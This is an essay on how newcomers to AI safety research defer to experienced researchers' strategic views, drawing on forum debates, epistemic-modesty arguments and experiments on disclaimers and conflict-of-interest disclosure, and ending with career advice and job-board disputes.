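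Telling everyone to form their own view can also do harm. When Nanda was entering the field, people told him this, and he thought it meant he had to settle whether AI safety was a real problem and which research was best before he graduated. Working on something because smart people recommended it seemed bad and low-status to him. The stress almost made him give up. When a reader later asked how many people who try to form their own views have problems like this, he guessed maybe 40%, but warned that the people who tell him about it aren't a fair sample.

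Others under the same pressure will pretend to have views of their own. Wentworth thinks that people who feel like impostors are mostly right, because the typical person in most fields has no real model of how the work succeeds. Employers expect one anyway, and only the few who do understand the field can spot a fake. His main objection is that pretending leaves people little room to learn. He would like them to admit that they are at an early stage and treat learning as their main job. A field that looks down on deference makes this harder, since a newcomer can always present a borrowed opinion as her own.

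Working alone from a blank page makes it harder to bluff, but it won't make anyone an expert. A serious estimate of timelines draws on economics, computer hardware, politics and more, and Nanda points out that a PhD takes years to give someone an expert's view of one small area. He was still very confused after more than a year of full-time safety research. He argues that thinking for yourself is a matter of degree. At first he believed AGI was scary because smart people thought so, and he gradually replaced that reason with more detailed arguments that still relied on other people's conclusions. Similarly, the fellow can understand the step about planted goals and take the one about companies on trust, as long as she knows which one she is taking on trust.

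People also disagree about whether this understanding has to come before research or grows out of it. Nanda thinks it mostly grows out of research. He did three internships, asked the researchers he met why their work mattered, and joined Anthropic without being sure it was his best option. His views on interpretability became clearer once he was doing it. The writer who talked to the 75 fellows partly agrees, and would probably prefer a fellowship that pushes people to publish to one that produces thirty deeply confused people and no papers.

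By contrast, the commenter who invented Alice and Bob formed their views over months of reading, thinking and talking to other students, and found research mostly irrelevant to that process. They think work on a topic teaches you about that topic but won't give you an overall view of AI risk, because nobody can run experiments on AGI. This view fits better with the evidence that skills transfer poorly between fields.

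How much of this a newcomer needs depends on the job. Nanda says that engineers, research assistants and people who run organisations can do great work by finding someone they trust and following that person's advice. He agrees that anyone who wants to lead alignment research needs their own views, whether or not those views turn out to be accurate. He suggests spending perhaps 10% of one's time on high-level questions over the long run, and more before a big career decision. In a ten-week fellowship, 10% is five working days, which is enough for the blank page and a careful look at one step of the argument.

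## The case for deferring to experienced researchers and saying so

In a 2023 LessWrong discussion of the MATS fellowship, a commenter argued that if a field makes any progress at all, the people who have worked in it longest should know things that newcomers don't. Two worries had come up about bringing new people into AI safety: they might fill the field with naive opinions, and they might defer too much to their mentors. The commenter thought these worries were in tension, since newcomers have naive opinions partly because they defer too little, picking up their skills and research taste from other newcomers instead of from experts. The commenter wanted newcomers to start by accepting what experienced people tell them, and wanted more mentors who are willing to teach and don't think deference is bad.

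The reply on behalf of MATS agreed with much of this. MATS had generally not accepted people without mentors, because it thought that learning from a mentor's accumulated knowledge was the quickest way to become a strong, original researcher. If nobody learned what the experts know, the field would fill with overconfident beginners, who might all make the same basic mistakes. But nobody would question mentors' views if everyone simply adopted them, so MATS wants fellows to learn how a mentor sees the problem without deferring to that view.

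The commenter's argument supports learning from a mentor more strongly than deferring to him, since a fellow who follows his explanation no longer has to take his word for it. But he can't explain everything he knows in ten weeks, so the fellow will have to take some of it on trust, and she is better off trusting him than another fellow who arrived the same week. The argument also depends on how much progress researchers have made. Interpretability researchers clearly know more about probes than they did a few years ago, but it is much less clear that they know more about what governments will do.

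### Epistemic modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that on almost any question, people should believe whatever an idealised consensus of experts would imply, and give their own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally reliable person.

His main argument is about two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They have shared all their reasons, but Adam is still 80% sure a certain tree is an oak and Beatrice is only 40% sure. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows that the two are equally reliable. His best guess is 60%, and if they had the same argument about 10,000 trees, he would do better by averaging their estimates than by siding with either of them. Adam knows everything Oliver knows about their reliability, so he should say 60% too. He may feel that Beatrice hasn't understood one of his reasons, but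 she feels the same about him. He also can't adjust the 60% to account for his own reasons, because they are already part of his 80%.

If people's guesses are independent and right on average, averaging them divides the typical error by the square root of the number of people, so ten people cut it to about a third and a hundred people to a tenth. Lewis gives up on averaging when some people know much more than others. He compares the layperson's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock, since someone who can read the clock learns practically nothing more about the time from the sundial.

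He expects readers to object that the experts are biased or have a poor record of prediction, and he answers by asking, "How are you better?" The question applies quite directly to AI strategy, where newcomers have had no more feedback than the researchers and have usually spent less time on the subject.

Lewis is also suspicious of knock-down arguments. A first-year economics student may learn that a minimum wage must hurt low-paid workers, since firms will dismiss anyone who is worth less to them than the wage. But 38 economists in the United States, who presumably knew this argument, were about evenly divided when polled on whether a minimum wage would reduce such workers' employment. Similarly, a fellow who thinks she has found a fatal flaw in a famous research agenda in her second week should suspect that its supporters already know about it. Lewis suggests telling the experts and seeing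 whether they change their minds.

The method is harder to use when it isn't obvious who the experts are. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether bombs could become thousands of times more powerful. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. He suggests checking whether the two groups had talked and which had changed its mind, or what a third party with access to both had decided. Here, governments had sided with the physicists. But he admits that this checking starts to look like studying the question yourself.

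One of his modifications is to work out for yourself what an answer depends on and take only the numbers from other people. Instead of copying her mentor's 40%, the fellow could ask people who study the models whether planted goals resemble natural ones, and ask people who know the companies whether those companies will act on what researchers find. After a bad result, she would know which number to ask about again.

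### Yudkowsky's rebuttal

Yudkowsky gave the best-known reply to this kind of modesty. He thinks it makes people judge their own reliability by one very general fact, such as "I think my reasoning is good", which is also true of every crank, and ignore everything else they know about themselves. By the same rule, nobody could be confident of being awake. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers often believe they are awake, so anyone who considered only their belief that they were awake would have to give a 33% chance to being in a dream. Yudkowsky thinks people who are awake have much better evidence than that and should use it, even if a dreamer doing the same would wrongly conclude that they were awake. Similarly, someone who has studied common reasoning errors and practised avoiding them can count this in their own favour.

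He also points out that modest people don't defer to everyone. Most people believe in God, but many defenders of modesty don't, so they must be using their own judgement to decide whose opinions count. Lewis accepts that nobody can defer without some starting beliefs about who is reliable. He puts his own credence in God at 10%, mostly discounting the worldwide majority because people don't arrive at their religion independently.

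In the discussion under *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis reduced the disagreement to two claims that he thinks Yudkowsky's position requires. The first is that experts in a fair number of subjects are so badly organised for finding the truth that a careful outsider can beat them, and the second is that outsiders can reliably tell which subjects these are. Lewis thought that Yudkowsky's circle had one big success, on AI, and little else to justify its confidence, while a defender of the circle thought its record was very strong. As Lewis said, a handful of examples couldn't settle this, because neither approach is expected to be right every time.

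For a newcomer, the two positions are closer than they sound. Yudkowsky allows people to trust themselves over others when they have evidence that they do better, and someone in the first month of a fellowship has hardly any such evidence. He also learned to defer to a colleague, Anna Salamon, after they disagreed about how to develop a lesson on sunk costs. She wanted to improvise the lesson and see what happened, while he insisted on writing a careful script. The script took about two months and failed. After that, he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons.

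Modesty is less useful where experts disagree, as they do about timelines. Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer in such cases, which doesn't help a fellow decide what to work on. And if everyone followed the experts, nobody would discover anything new. To avoid this, Lewis suggests keeping two estimates, one based on a person's own reasoning and one that also accounts for other people's views, much as Aird later recommended. A person can then spend years on a theory while accepting that it is probably wrong. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories but says that someone in his position, if made dictator, should adopt the policy that most economists favour.

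Lewis doesn't think people in AI safety are modest in practice. He complains that people in effective altruism and the community around LessWrong are overconfident when they disagree with outside experts, but show "agreement approaching fawning obeisance to a small set of people" within their own circle. He would rather they deferred to more people and chose those people better.

### Ten tools

In the comments under *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen estimates that becoming an expert on one of the main strategic questions about AI would take at least a career. Even people who take his advice to investigate will defer on the other questions, so he wants to know how they can defer with less harm to everyone else. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) lists ten tools, which he says he uses only a bit.

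The first step is to notice that you are deferring. You may be deferring if an idea comes with a person's name attached, if you can't remember the arguments for it or say what would change your mind, or if you feel nervous about saying the opposite. Another sign is feeling slightly smug that you are passing on what informed people already know.

Someone who admits, "I'm against this, but I haven't thought about it much," can then explore the reasons out loud without having to justify their view or change their mind on the spot.

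The third is to separate what you want to question from what you will keep deferring on. Benson-Tilsen takes this from Descartes, who adopted provisional moral rules while he doubted everything else, much as a person needs somewhere to live while rebuilding their house. A fellow could spend her evenings asking whether her whole agenda makes sense and still do the experiments she promised her mentor.

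His fourth tool is to respect how much effort it takes to investigate a question. He considers it most respectable to solve a problem yourself and show people the solution, and least respectable to defer while pretending not to. He thinks deferring and saying so is in between, but respectable enough.

The fifth is to treat deference as something you can withdraw, and to keep a record, preferably a public one, of how often the people you follow turn out to be right. For example, a fellow whose mentor predicts that companies will adopt a certain safety test within a year can write the prediction down and check it when the year is up.

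Benson-Tilsen's sixth suggestion is for arguments. Some communities expect people to defend a claim or give it up when challenged, but someone who is deferring can't honestly defend it. He suggests that they tell the challenger to debate Carol, the person they are deferring to, and promise to reconsider if Carol loses. He would apply the rule of defending a claim or giving it up more strictly to people like Carol than to their followers, though he acknowledges that this is awkward if they never asked for followers.

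Saying where you heard a claim makes it easier for others to correct you. If someone says that a drug causes brain bleeds and names the study, a listener who knows the subject may be able to tell them that the study's analysis was botched. Without the source, the listener can't do much with the claim.

With the eighth, people explain what would make them stop trusting their source. Benson-Tilsen says it would be hard to argue him out of an expert's opinion on the origin of COVID-19 by discussing genetics. He might stop trusting the expert if someone showed him that the expert had made obvious mistakes, or had a history of plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong.

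People who defer to experts can separate their own contribution from what they are passing on. Instead of saying "Alignment is hard," they can say "Every expert whose writing makes sense to me thinks alignment is hard, but I haven't tried it myself." The listener then knows that the speaker has contributed only a judgement about which writers make sense.

The last option is to base your case on something you can judge without deferring. A fellow choosing between two projects may not need a view on whether AGI will come in 2032 or 2040 if she would choose the same project either way.

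### Saying whom you follow

Several of these tools involve telling people whose opinion you are repeating, which Clarke had already proposed for timelines in 2022. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, he suspects that few people who report timelines have formed their own view, and that everything the community knows about timelines may come from about ten people. If people don't say whom they are deferring to, listeners will treat each repetition as new evidence. Those listeners will become too sure of their estimates and may think the question is mostly settled. Groups of friends may also converge on a date for no good reason, and people who never discuss how they defer never have to check whether their method makes sense.

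By Lewis's arithmetic, a hundred independent estimates would cut the error by a factor of ten. If those hundred people are repeating the estimates of ten others, with ten followers each, the error falls only by a factor of about three, even though a hundred people appear to agree.

Clarke gives three examples of what people could say instead. One person has put their own numbers into Cotra's forecasting framework after half an hour's thought and got a median of 2030, but hasn't studied her report closely enough to know whether they accept its assumptions. Another defers to Cotra because "she seems to have thought the most about it". The third has no independent view and doesn't know whom to defer to. All three answers are more useful than a date alone. Clarke also wants anyone who asks about someone's timelines to ask how that person arrived at them.

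Benson-Tilsen's version is "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X". He wishes he had said something like this when people asked why he worked on decision theory. If five fellows all expect AGI within five years and each simply says so, a listener who disagrees has to argue with an apparent consensus. If each adds "mainly because Alice thinks so", the listener knows that all five are relying mainly on one person's opinion. The listener can then check whether Alice still holds that view, or ever did, and read her reasons. If the listener finds a mistake in them, all five fellows have a reason to reconsider.

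People who have already adjusted their estimates towards others' should also say so. Lewis adds a third person, Charlie, to the argument about the oak. Beatrice has moved from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and reports only the new figure. Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%, averages the three figures and gets 60%. If Beatrice had reported her original 40%, he would have got 53%. Lewis concludes that it is usually more helpful for people to give their own impressions in public. Claire Zabel, commenting on the essay, thought it best to give both figures, and worried that calls for modesty would lead people to report only the adjusted one.

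One reader of *The problem of graceful deference* had been following almost the opposite rule, which was to answer a challenge by giving the best arguments for your position and seeing whether they survive. You needn't change your mind if you lose, since your real reasons may be hard to put into words, but everyone learns how good the arguments are. The reader then suggested combining the two approaches by saying what caused the belief and then giving the best argument for it separately. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people should give both if they can, and thought they usually could with practice. This seems right, provided they say which is which. Otherwise a critic may spend an hour refuting an argument that the belief never depended on.

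Naming a source won't reveal all deference, because people don't always know they are deferring. A commenter on Clarke's post warned that when someone gives technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away, the listener may use them as an excuse to adopt that number. The listener also rarely knows which counterarguments the speaker left out. Another commenter described the reverse habit of becoming more confident in short timelines because a sceptic such as the psychologist Gary Marcus disagrees.

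### What it costs

It isn't clear that people will say whom they defer to. One commenter on Clarke's post had spent a year asking people this, and reported that they often didn't answer. In 2018 the commenter heard more than a dozen people predict that AI would soon pass a certain threshold, on the grounds that smart people they trusted had said so. The commenter spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, but almost none of the people repeating it could explain why anyone should believe it.

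Admitting deference may also lose a newcomer some respect, especially from people who think everyone should have their own view, but independence has drawbacks too. Someone whom Benson-Tilsen had mentored, and advised not to defer, commented on *Tools for deferring gracefully* that social pressure, grantmakers and selection all push people to defer even when they know they are doing it. Unlike those who go along with the group, people who openly disagree have to be ready to defend their whole argument from scratch to anyone who asks. Even quiet disagreement shows in conversation and can lose someone useful connections. Benson-Tilsen replied that this was a bad situation and that it breaks many of his tools, at least when one person uses them alone.

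Nobody has measured either of these drawbacks, but if both are real, a newcomer is safest agreeing with prominent people and not mentioning why, which is what Clarke and Benson-Tilsen want to prevent. It would probably help if senior researchers went first, since they lose little by saying they got their timelines mostly from someone else. Clarke's request that listeners ask where a view came from also helps, because a newcomer who is asked doesn't have to volunteer the admission.

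### Choosing whom to follow

Newcomers can follow advice to defer to the right people only if they can find them. *Tools for deferring gracefully* leaves open how to do this and whose recommendations to trust. If there is nobody good to follow, it suggests funding people who might become good enough.

Even people who have followed the field for years disagree about how good Yudkowsky's strategic judgment is. Benson-Tilsen calls him the best strategic thinker on the danger from AGI, but thinks that deferring to him was still harmful. Wei Dai, who has worked on decision theory, replied that Yudkowsky had made several strategic mistakes that were obvious at the time, such as believing that a small team could win the race to build AI while also making it safe. Dai thought that anyone planning a career in the field could have studied these questions first. Another reader took him to mean that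 people had deferred to the wrong person, and that this may have caused some of the harm that Benson-Tilsen blames on deference itself. A fellow in her first week is unlikely to settle a question that the two of them still disagree about after years of reading Yudkowsky.

She can still say whom she has chosen to defer to. This won't make the choice any better, but it lets people who know more, possibly including that researcher, tell her what is wrong with it. If she tells Nanda that she believes something about AI strategy mainly because he does, he can at least tell her how unsure he is.

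## Why people defer even when asked not to

In his post on research and strategy, Nanda says he tries to have good strategic views but warns readers not to assume that he succeeds. One reader replied that Nanda could repeat the post at the end of every talk and some junior researchers would still leave deferring to him. Nanda agreed. He found this annoying because of its effect on how people in the field form their beliefs, though he admitted that he benefits when people respect his opinion. He added that he mainly wanted people to defer more intelligently in general, rather than to defer less to him in particular, and had used himself as the example to avoid singling out anyone else.

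### Explanations from the discussion

One reader blamed the halo effect, in which people assume that someone who is very good at one thing is good at other things too. Another gave a personal example, having gone to one of Nanda's conference sessions thinking that a man who came top of his class in mathematics at Cambridge must be one of the smartest people in the world, and that smart people are right about lots of things. If this is why people defer, a disclaimer should work once it convinces them that research and strategy take different skills, even if they admire the research as much as before.

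The same reader thought most of the questions Nanda gets come from his status and the chance that he knows what insiders are saying, rather than from the halo effect. People ask film stars and athletes about geopolitics, and an audience would probably ask a rich heiress about AI risk even if she had never done any research. If so, a disclaimer about his judgement should make little difference, since someone who wants news from inside Google DeepMind doesn't need Nanda to be a good strategist. He should also lose some of this attention if he left the company, even if his judgement stayed the same, and people who care about his status should agree with him more readily when he can hear them.

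But people can ask someone questions without deferring to them. People would ask the heiress questions, though few would plan a career around her answers.

The reader who doubted that repeating the post would help compared Nanda to the hero of Monty Python's film *Life of Brian*, who tells a crowd that he isn't the Messiah, which they take as further proof that he is. Similarly, when a researcher asks people not to trust his judgement, some may think he is humble and realistic, and trust it more.

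People may defer to a researcher because they have nobody better to ask. In that case, the researcher's request not to defer should lower their confidence without changing whom they follow, until someone points them to a better adviser.

### When modesty is a reason for trust

The crowd in the film is being ridiculous, but it can be reasonable to trust someone more because of a disclaimer. Take the earlier invented figure of 25% for the chance that a researcher with a strong record is a good strategist. Suppose that half of the good strategists add a disclaimer, because they know how hard the subject is, and only a quarter of the others do. The chance that a researcher who adds one is a good strategist is then

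(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75) = 40%.

If good and bad strategists are equally likely to add a disclaimer, the chance that someone who adds one is a good strategist stays at 25%. So a disclaimer that everyone gives out of habit shouldn't earn anyone extra trust.

In *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015), participants read an email from an insurance agent who recommended one of two identical car insurance policies. In some versions, the agent disclosed that he earned a higher commission on that policy, and in some of those he added that the law required him to say so. Participants discounted his advice when he disclosed the commission, and discounted it further when they knew he had to, at least partly because they trusted him less. They seem to have given him some credit for honesty when he appeared to volunteer the information, but not enough to offset the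 effect of the disclosure.

Surgeons tend to favour surgery, and some tell their patients so, which may increase patients' trust more than their caution. University of Utah Health's *When Doctors Admit Bias, Patients Are More Likely to Trust Them* (2016) describes a study of 219 men with prostate cancer and their surgeons at four hospitals for US veterans. Of the 35 men whose surgeon admitted a bias towards operating, 25 (71%) had surgery, compared with 47 of the other 184 (26%). The surgeons who admitted a bias also tended to recommend surgery more strongly, which may account for much of this difference.

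The researchers then ran a randomised experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor play a surgeon. When he admitted his bias, the men trusted his expertise more and 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when he didn't. The difference was much smaller than in the hospitals, but it is better evidence that the admission itself had an effect.

The actor also reminded the men that he knew more about surgery than about radiation, the main alternative. He was claiming expertise as well as admitting a limitation, so the result could come from a halo effect rather than from humility. A researcher who says "I'm only an interpretability person" similarly reminds the audience what he is famous for.

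People may also accept a general warning but make an exception for someone they know. In *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, people gave their own doctor an average trust score of 20.5 and the medical profession 15.4. After the government began publishing drug companies' payments to doctors, trust in the profession fell by only about a third of a point. A fellow might likewise believe that most researchers are poor strategists but still think her mentor is a good one.

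### Going along without believing

Some experiments support the idea that people follow advice for social reasons. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes one in which people chose between two rolls of a die for prizes. One roll was worth more than twice as much as the other on average, but some advisers would get a prize only if the chooser took the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of choosers took it if the advisers kept quiet about their interest, compared with 81% if they had to disclose it.

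Choosers who knew about the adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but followed it more often, because they felt pressure to help the adviser and found it awkward to refuse. In follow-up experiments, people were less likely to take the bad advice if they could choose in private, or if someone other than the adviser secretly told them about the conflict.

In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. A man offered ferry passengers either $5 or a lottery that paid less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose the lottery, 42% chose it, even though they trusted him less.

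A disclaimer about strategy probably doesn't create this pressure. The passengers worried about insulting the man or costing him his bonus, but someone who ignores Nanda's strategic views is doing what he asked. Still, these experiments show that people can follow advice more even when they trust it less. If a fellow keeps working on her mentor's agenda after he has told her not to rely on him, she may no longer believe in it.

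Loewenstein and colleagues also have some evidence that people who got advice from a single adviser with a conflict of interest took it almost at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict, but only if they knew which adviser had the conflict, the biased advice was clearly biased, and both pieces of advice arrived together. Newcomers rarely get advice in this form. They may read a famous researcher's post months before they meet anyone who disagrees with it.

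### Numbers that stick

People may also defer because of anchoring, which nobody in the discussion mentioned. Once people have heard a number, they find it hard to ignore, even when they know it is random.

Cain's dissertation on disclosure, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports a small unpublished experiment on whether warnings help. Cain and a colleague asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after showing each student a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestion was random, and others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The rest got a vague warning that its author might have been trying to sway them one way or the other.

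Students who saw high suggestions gave answers about 0.7 standard deviations higher than those who saw low ones, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. The experiment had about 14 students for each combination of suggestion and warning, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Even so, it gives researchers a reason to be careful with numbers. If a researcher says "Don't take this seriously, but I'd guess 2030", the listener may forget the caveat more easily than the date. When the researcher has no better grounds for a date than the audience, it may be better not to give one.

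### What a disclaimer does to the speaker

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advisers give worse advice, because they feel their audience has been warned. They may also exaggerate to make up for how much they expect the audience to discount their advice.

In their experiment, 147 students took the role of adviser or estimator. The estimators guessed the value of jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers could study the jars closely, and some of them earned more if the estimators guessed too high. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers with this conflict suggested an average of $20.16 when they didn't have to disclose it and $24.16 when they did. The estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this, and their average error rose from $5.14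 to $6.69 with disclosure, about 0.8 of a standard deviation.

Cain acknowledges that people tended to undervalue the jars even when nobody had a reason to mislead them, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. He and his colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, using Pittsburgh house prices, which people could guess more accurately. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, but conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when their conflict was not disclosed and $255,394 when it was. The estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

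Later results are mixed. A direct replication of the house experiment also found that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, but found little or no evidence that estimators became less accurate. Combining the two experiments did suggest that disclosure cost estimators money. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found about as much deceptive advice and mistrust with disclosure as without it.

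In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) think that disclosure worked better in some experiments because they made lying unrealistically easy to spot. The advisers knew roughly what the right answer was, and feedback exposed those whose advice was too far from it. Where the right answer is less clear, a biased adviser can always claim to have meant well, and often did. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but if he and Banker are right, the less encouraging experiments are the better guide to AI strategy, because people get little feedback there.

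Nanda doesn't earn money when people guess too high, and a researcher who admits to being a weak strategist has no obvious reason to exaggerate. But after saying "these are only my guesses", a speaker may feel that the audience has been warned, and so guess more boldly and check less. If the audience remembers the guesses and forgets the warning, the disclaimer will have made things worse. This is speculation, because the advisers in these experiments disclosed their interests rather than their lack of skill.

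### General and specific disclaimers

A listener who is told "Don't rely on my strategic views" has to work out which views are strategic and how far to discount them. A more specific disclaimer would be "I haven't studied how AI companies decide whether to release a model, so ask someone who has." The closest evidence on whether specific disclaimers work better comes from adverts for investment funds.

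In the United States, adverts that promote a fund's past returns must also state that "past performance does not guarantee future results". *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) reports seven experiments on this kind of warning. In the first, 167 people compared two funds with the same average return, one whose returns had risen steadily and one whose returns had followed no pattern. Only some of them saw the warning. Across the experiments, the standard warning did not stop people from chasing long runs of good results.

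According to the American Marketing Association's *No Guarantee* (2021), people understood the warning that past performance guarantees nothing but misapplied it, taking it to mean that past performance was still a helpful guide. A stronger, clearer warning reduced their preference for long runs, but only if it directly addressed their belief that a run would continue.

An earlier study, *Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010), also tested disclaimers in fund adverts. Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* (2010) reports that students paid more attention to a warning that funds which have beaten their rivals generally don't keep doing so, though it didn't put them off completely. The researchers thought even this result overstated how well warnings work, because the students probably read the adverts more carefully than someone flipping through a magazine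 would.

Nanda's warning that readers shouldn't assume he succeeds has the same weakness as the standard warning about funds' past performance, because a reader can agree with it and still think he usually does succeed. It would be more useful to say that testing probes has taught him very little about whether a company would delay a product. But writing an honest disclaimer is harder for him than for fund regulators. Past returns barely predict a fund's future returns, whereas a research record is some evidence of strategic ability, so he can't honestly tell readers to ignore his record altogether.

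In Cain's experiment with 112 students, by contrast, specific warnings worked no better than a vague one. But those warnings were about what the source of a number wanted, while the stronger fund warnings corrected a mistaken belief about what past success shows, which is closer to what a disclaimer about research and strategy has to do. None of these experiments tested advising people to ask someone else. The experiment with two advisers comes closest, and it suggests that the researcher should give the other person's answer immediately rather than just name them.

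A researcher who says exactly what he hasn't studied is also less likely to lose newcomers' trust on what he has. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments with 1,766 people on advisers who gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict of interest. Trust in the advisers fell after the disclosure, which Sah and Feiler call a "disclosure penalty". A researcher who plays down all of his opinions could lose trust in a similar way on questions about probes, where newcomers should listen to him.

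### How far the experiments carry over

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public, who heard from one adviser once about something that mattered little to them. A fellow in AI safety has weeks to ask her mentor for his reasons, and she knows more about AI than the students knew about jars of coins, so she may handle a disclaimer better than they did.

But she also hears the same opinions repeatedly, in talks, on podcasts and from other fellows, and people who repeat a researcher's opinion often leave out his doubts. He may also later decide whether to hire her, which gives her a reason to agree with him regardless of how good a strategist he is. Because of these differences, it would be unwise to assume that effects here are the same size as in the experiments. The experiments support a weaker expectation, that a vague disclaimer will often have little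 effect and that one which also advertises the speaker's expertise may increase trust.

### A simple test

No published study seems to have measured what disclaimers do to people's beliefs within AI safety. It wouldn't be hard to do. Suppose 560 newcomers estimate the chance that a leading AI company will delay a release by at least three months in the next year because of what interpretability researchers find. They then read a well-known researcher's estimate and give their own again, in private. The organisers randomly assign each person to one of four versions:

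- the researcher's estimate alone;
- the estimate with a general request not to rely on the researcher's strategic views;
- the estimate with a statement that the researcher hasn't studied how companies make such decisions;
- the same statement, together with an estimate from someone who has studied them.

For each person, the organisers work out how far the estimate moved towards the researcher's:

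weight = (second estimate − first estimate) / (researcher's estimate − first estimate).

Someone who starts at 20%, reads the researcher's estimate of 60%, and ends at 40% has given the researcher a weight of 0.5. The analysis has to exclude people who already agreed with the researcher, since the formula would divide by zero. If individual weights have a standard deviation of about 0.3, a test with 140 people in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between the two groups. Finding that many people probably means recruiting from several fellowships.

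If the general request raises the average weight, the comparison with *Life of Brian* is apt. If only the statement about what the researcher hasn't studied lowers it, that supports the halo effect as an explanation, because the statement gives people a reason to doubt that skill at research carries over to strategy. If people have simply had nobody better to ask, the weight they give the researcher's view should fall mainly in the fourth group, although their confidence may already fall in the third. To test for status, the organisers could tell a random half of each group that the researcher will see their answers. A higher weight in that half would suggest that people are partly trying to please the researcher.

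The organisers should also ask a question the researcher knows a lot about, such as whether a certain probe will still work on a larger model. A good disclaimer would reduce the weight people give his view on the question about companies without changing the weight they give his view on the one about probes. Both questions would have answers within about a year, so the organisers could check whether the people who deferred less were also more accurate.

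## How mentors, career advice and funders spread strategic views

A new fellow has usually picked up many strategic views from other people before a mentor tells her not to rely on his. She may have taken an introductory course, read career advice and filled in an application that asked which dangers from AI matter most. Later she will probably need a grant or a job. At each step, other people have already made some of the strategic choices, and she can question some more easily than others.

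### Introductory courses

AI Safety Fundamentals, from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, is a well-known introduction to the field. The people who run a course like this choose the readings, and so decide which threat models and research agendas beginners meet first. Beginners can disagree with the readings but are unlikely to notice what was left out. In 2023, MATS wanted its applicants to know the field about as well as someone who had finished this course, so anyone hoping for a mentor there had a reason to learn the field as the course presented it. By its *Summer 2026* programme, MATS no longer required applicants to have any experience of AI safety.

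Nobody really knows how much such courses change people's minds. BlueDot has claimed that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters (2026, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*) points out that BlueDot didn't define the term or explain how it got the figure. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the course, wrote in 2024 that people sign up because they are already interested, so the organisers can't tell which of the participants' later steps the course caused. The same problem applies to opinions, since someone who has read LessWrong for a year may already hold Yudkowsky's views before finding them in the reading list.

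### Career advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours publishes career guides, interviews and a job board. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* gives the recommendation "it's complicated" to people considering jobs at companies that build the most capable AI systems. It says such a job may be the best option for some readers but some roles could be extremely harmful, so people should scrutinize both the role and the company and be willing to leave. Koehler (2024) posted a revised version of this advice on the Effective Altruism Forum and explained that the previous year's events had made 80,000 Hours more worried about these companies.

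80,000 Hours based the advice partly on three surveys of people it regards as experts, so a reader who follows the advice also relies on its judgement of who the experts are. It has also published a collection of anonymous experts' opinions on whether to work on making AI more capable. Anonymity may have made these experts more frank, but a reader can't name the person she is deferring to, as Clarke asks, or check whether that person works for one of the companies.

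80,000 Hours' job board has caused more argument than its articles. In early 2024, Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argued that even safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic probably do more harm than good. Ellen reasoned that their methods can help the companies build more useful products, that managers can move them to work they never signed up for, and that a visible safety team helps a company win over recruits, politicians and customers. Nine months earlier, Ellen had written to 80,000 Hours about listed jobs that seemed to help the companies grow. It took down one but kept listing others, such as product engineering and IT support.

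Part of Ellen's complaint was that people browsing the board could go straight from a listing to the company's page without seeing the warnings in the articles. Ellen suggested putting a link to those warnings just above the button that opens the job.

Benjamin, a staff member at 80,000 Hours, replied that safety research at these companies isn't harmful overall. He wrote that even a job there outside safety could be the best next step for some readers, which was the main reason the job board listed such jobs. Another commenter agreed, arguing that if a safety-minded person turns down the job, someone who cares less about safety will take it, and that the beliefs of people in an organisation tend to converge. A third asked whether 80,000 Hours was making the companies look better by association, a version of the halo effect in which people who admire the adviser come to admire the employer.

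After a later complaint about OpenAI, the person who runs the job board replied that a listing isn't an endorsement of the employer. By then the board had restricted its OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work.

This answer is incomplete. The job board described its jobs as "handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems". Whether a job at an AI company does that depends on whether worried employees make the company safer or mostly help it grow. 80,000 Hours has argued for its answer to this strategic question at length, but people who see only the listing get the answer without the argument. Ellen's link would help with this, and 80,000 Hours could add it without agreeing with Ellen about anything else.

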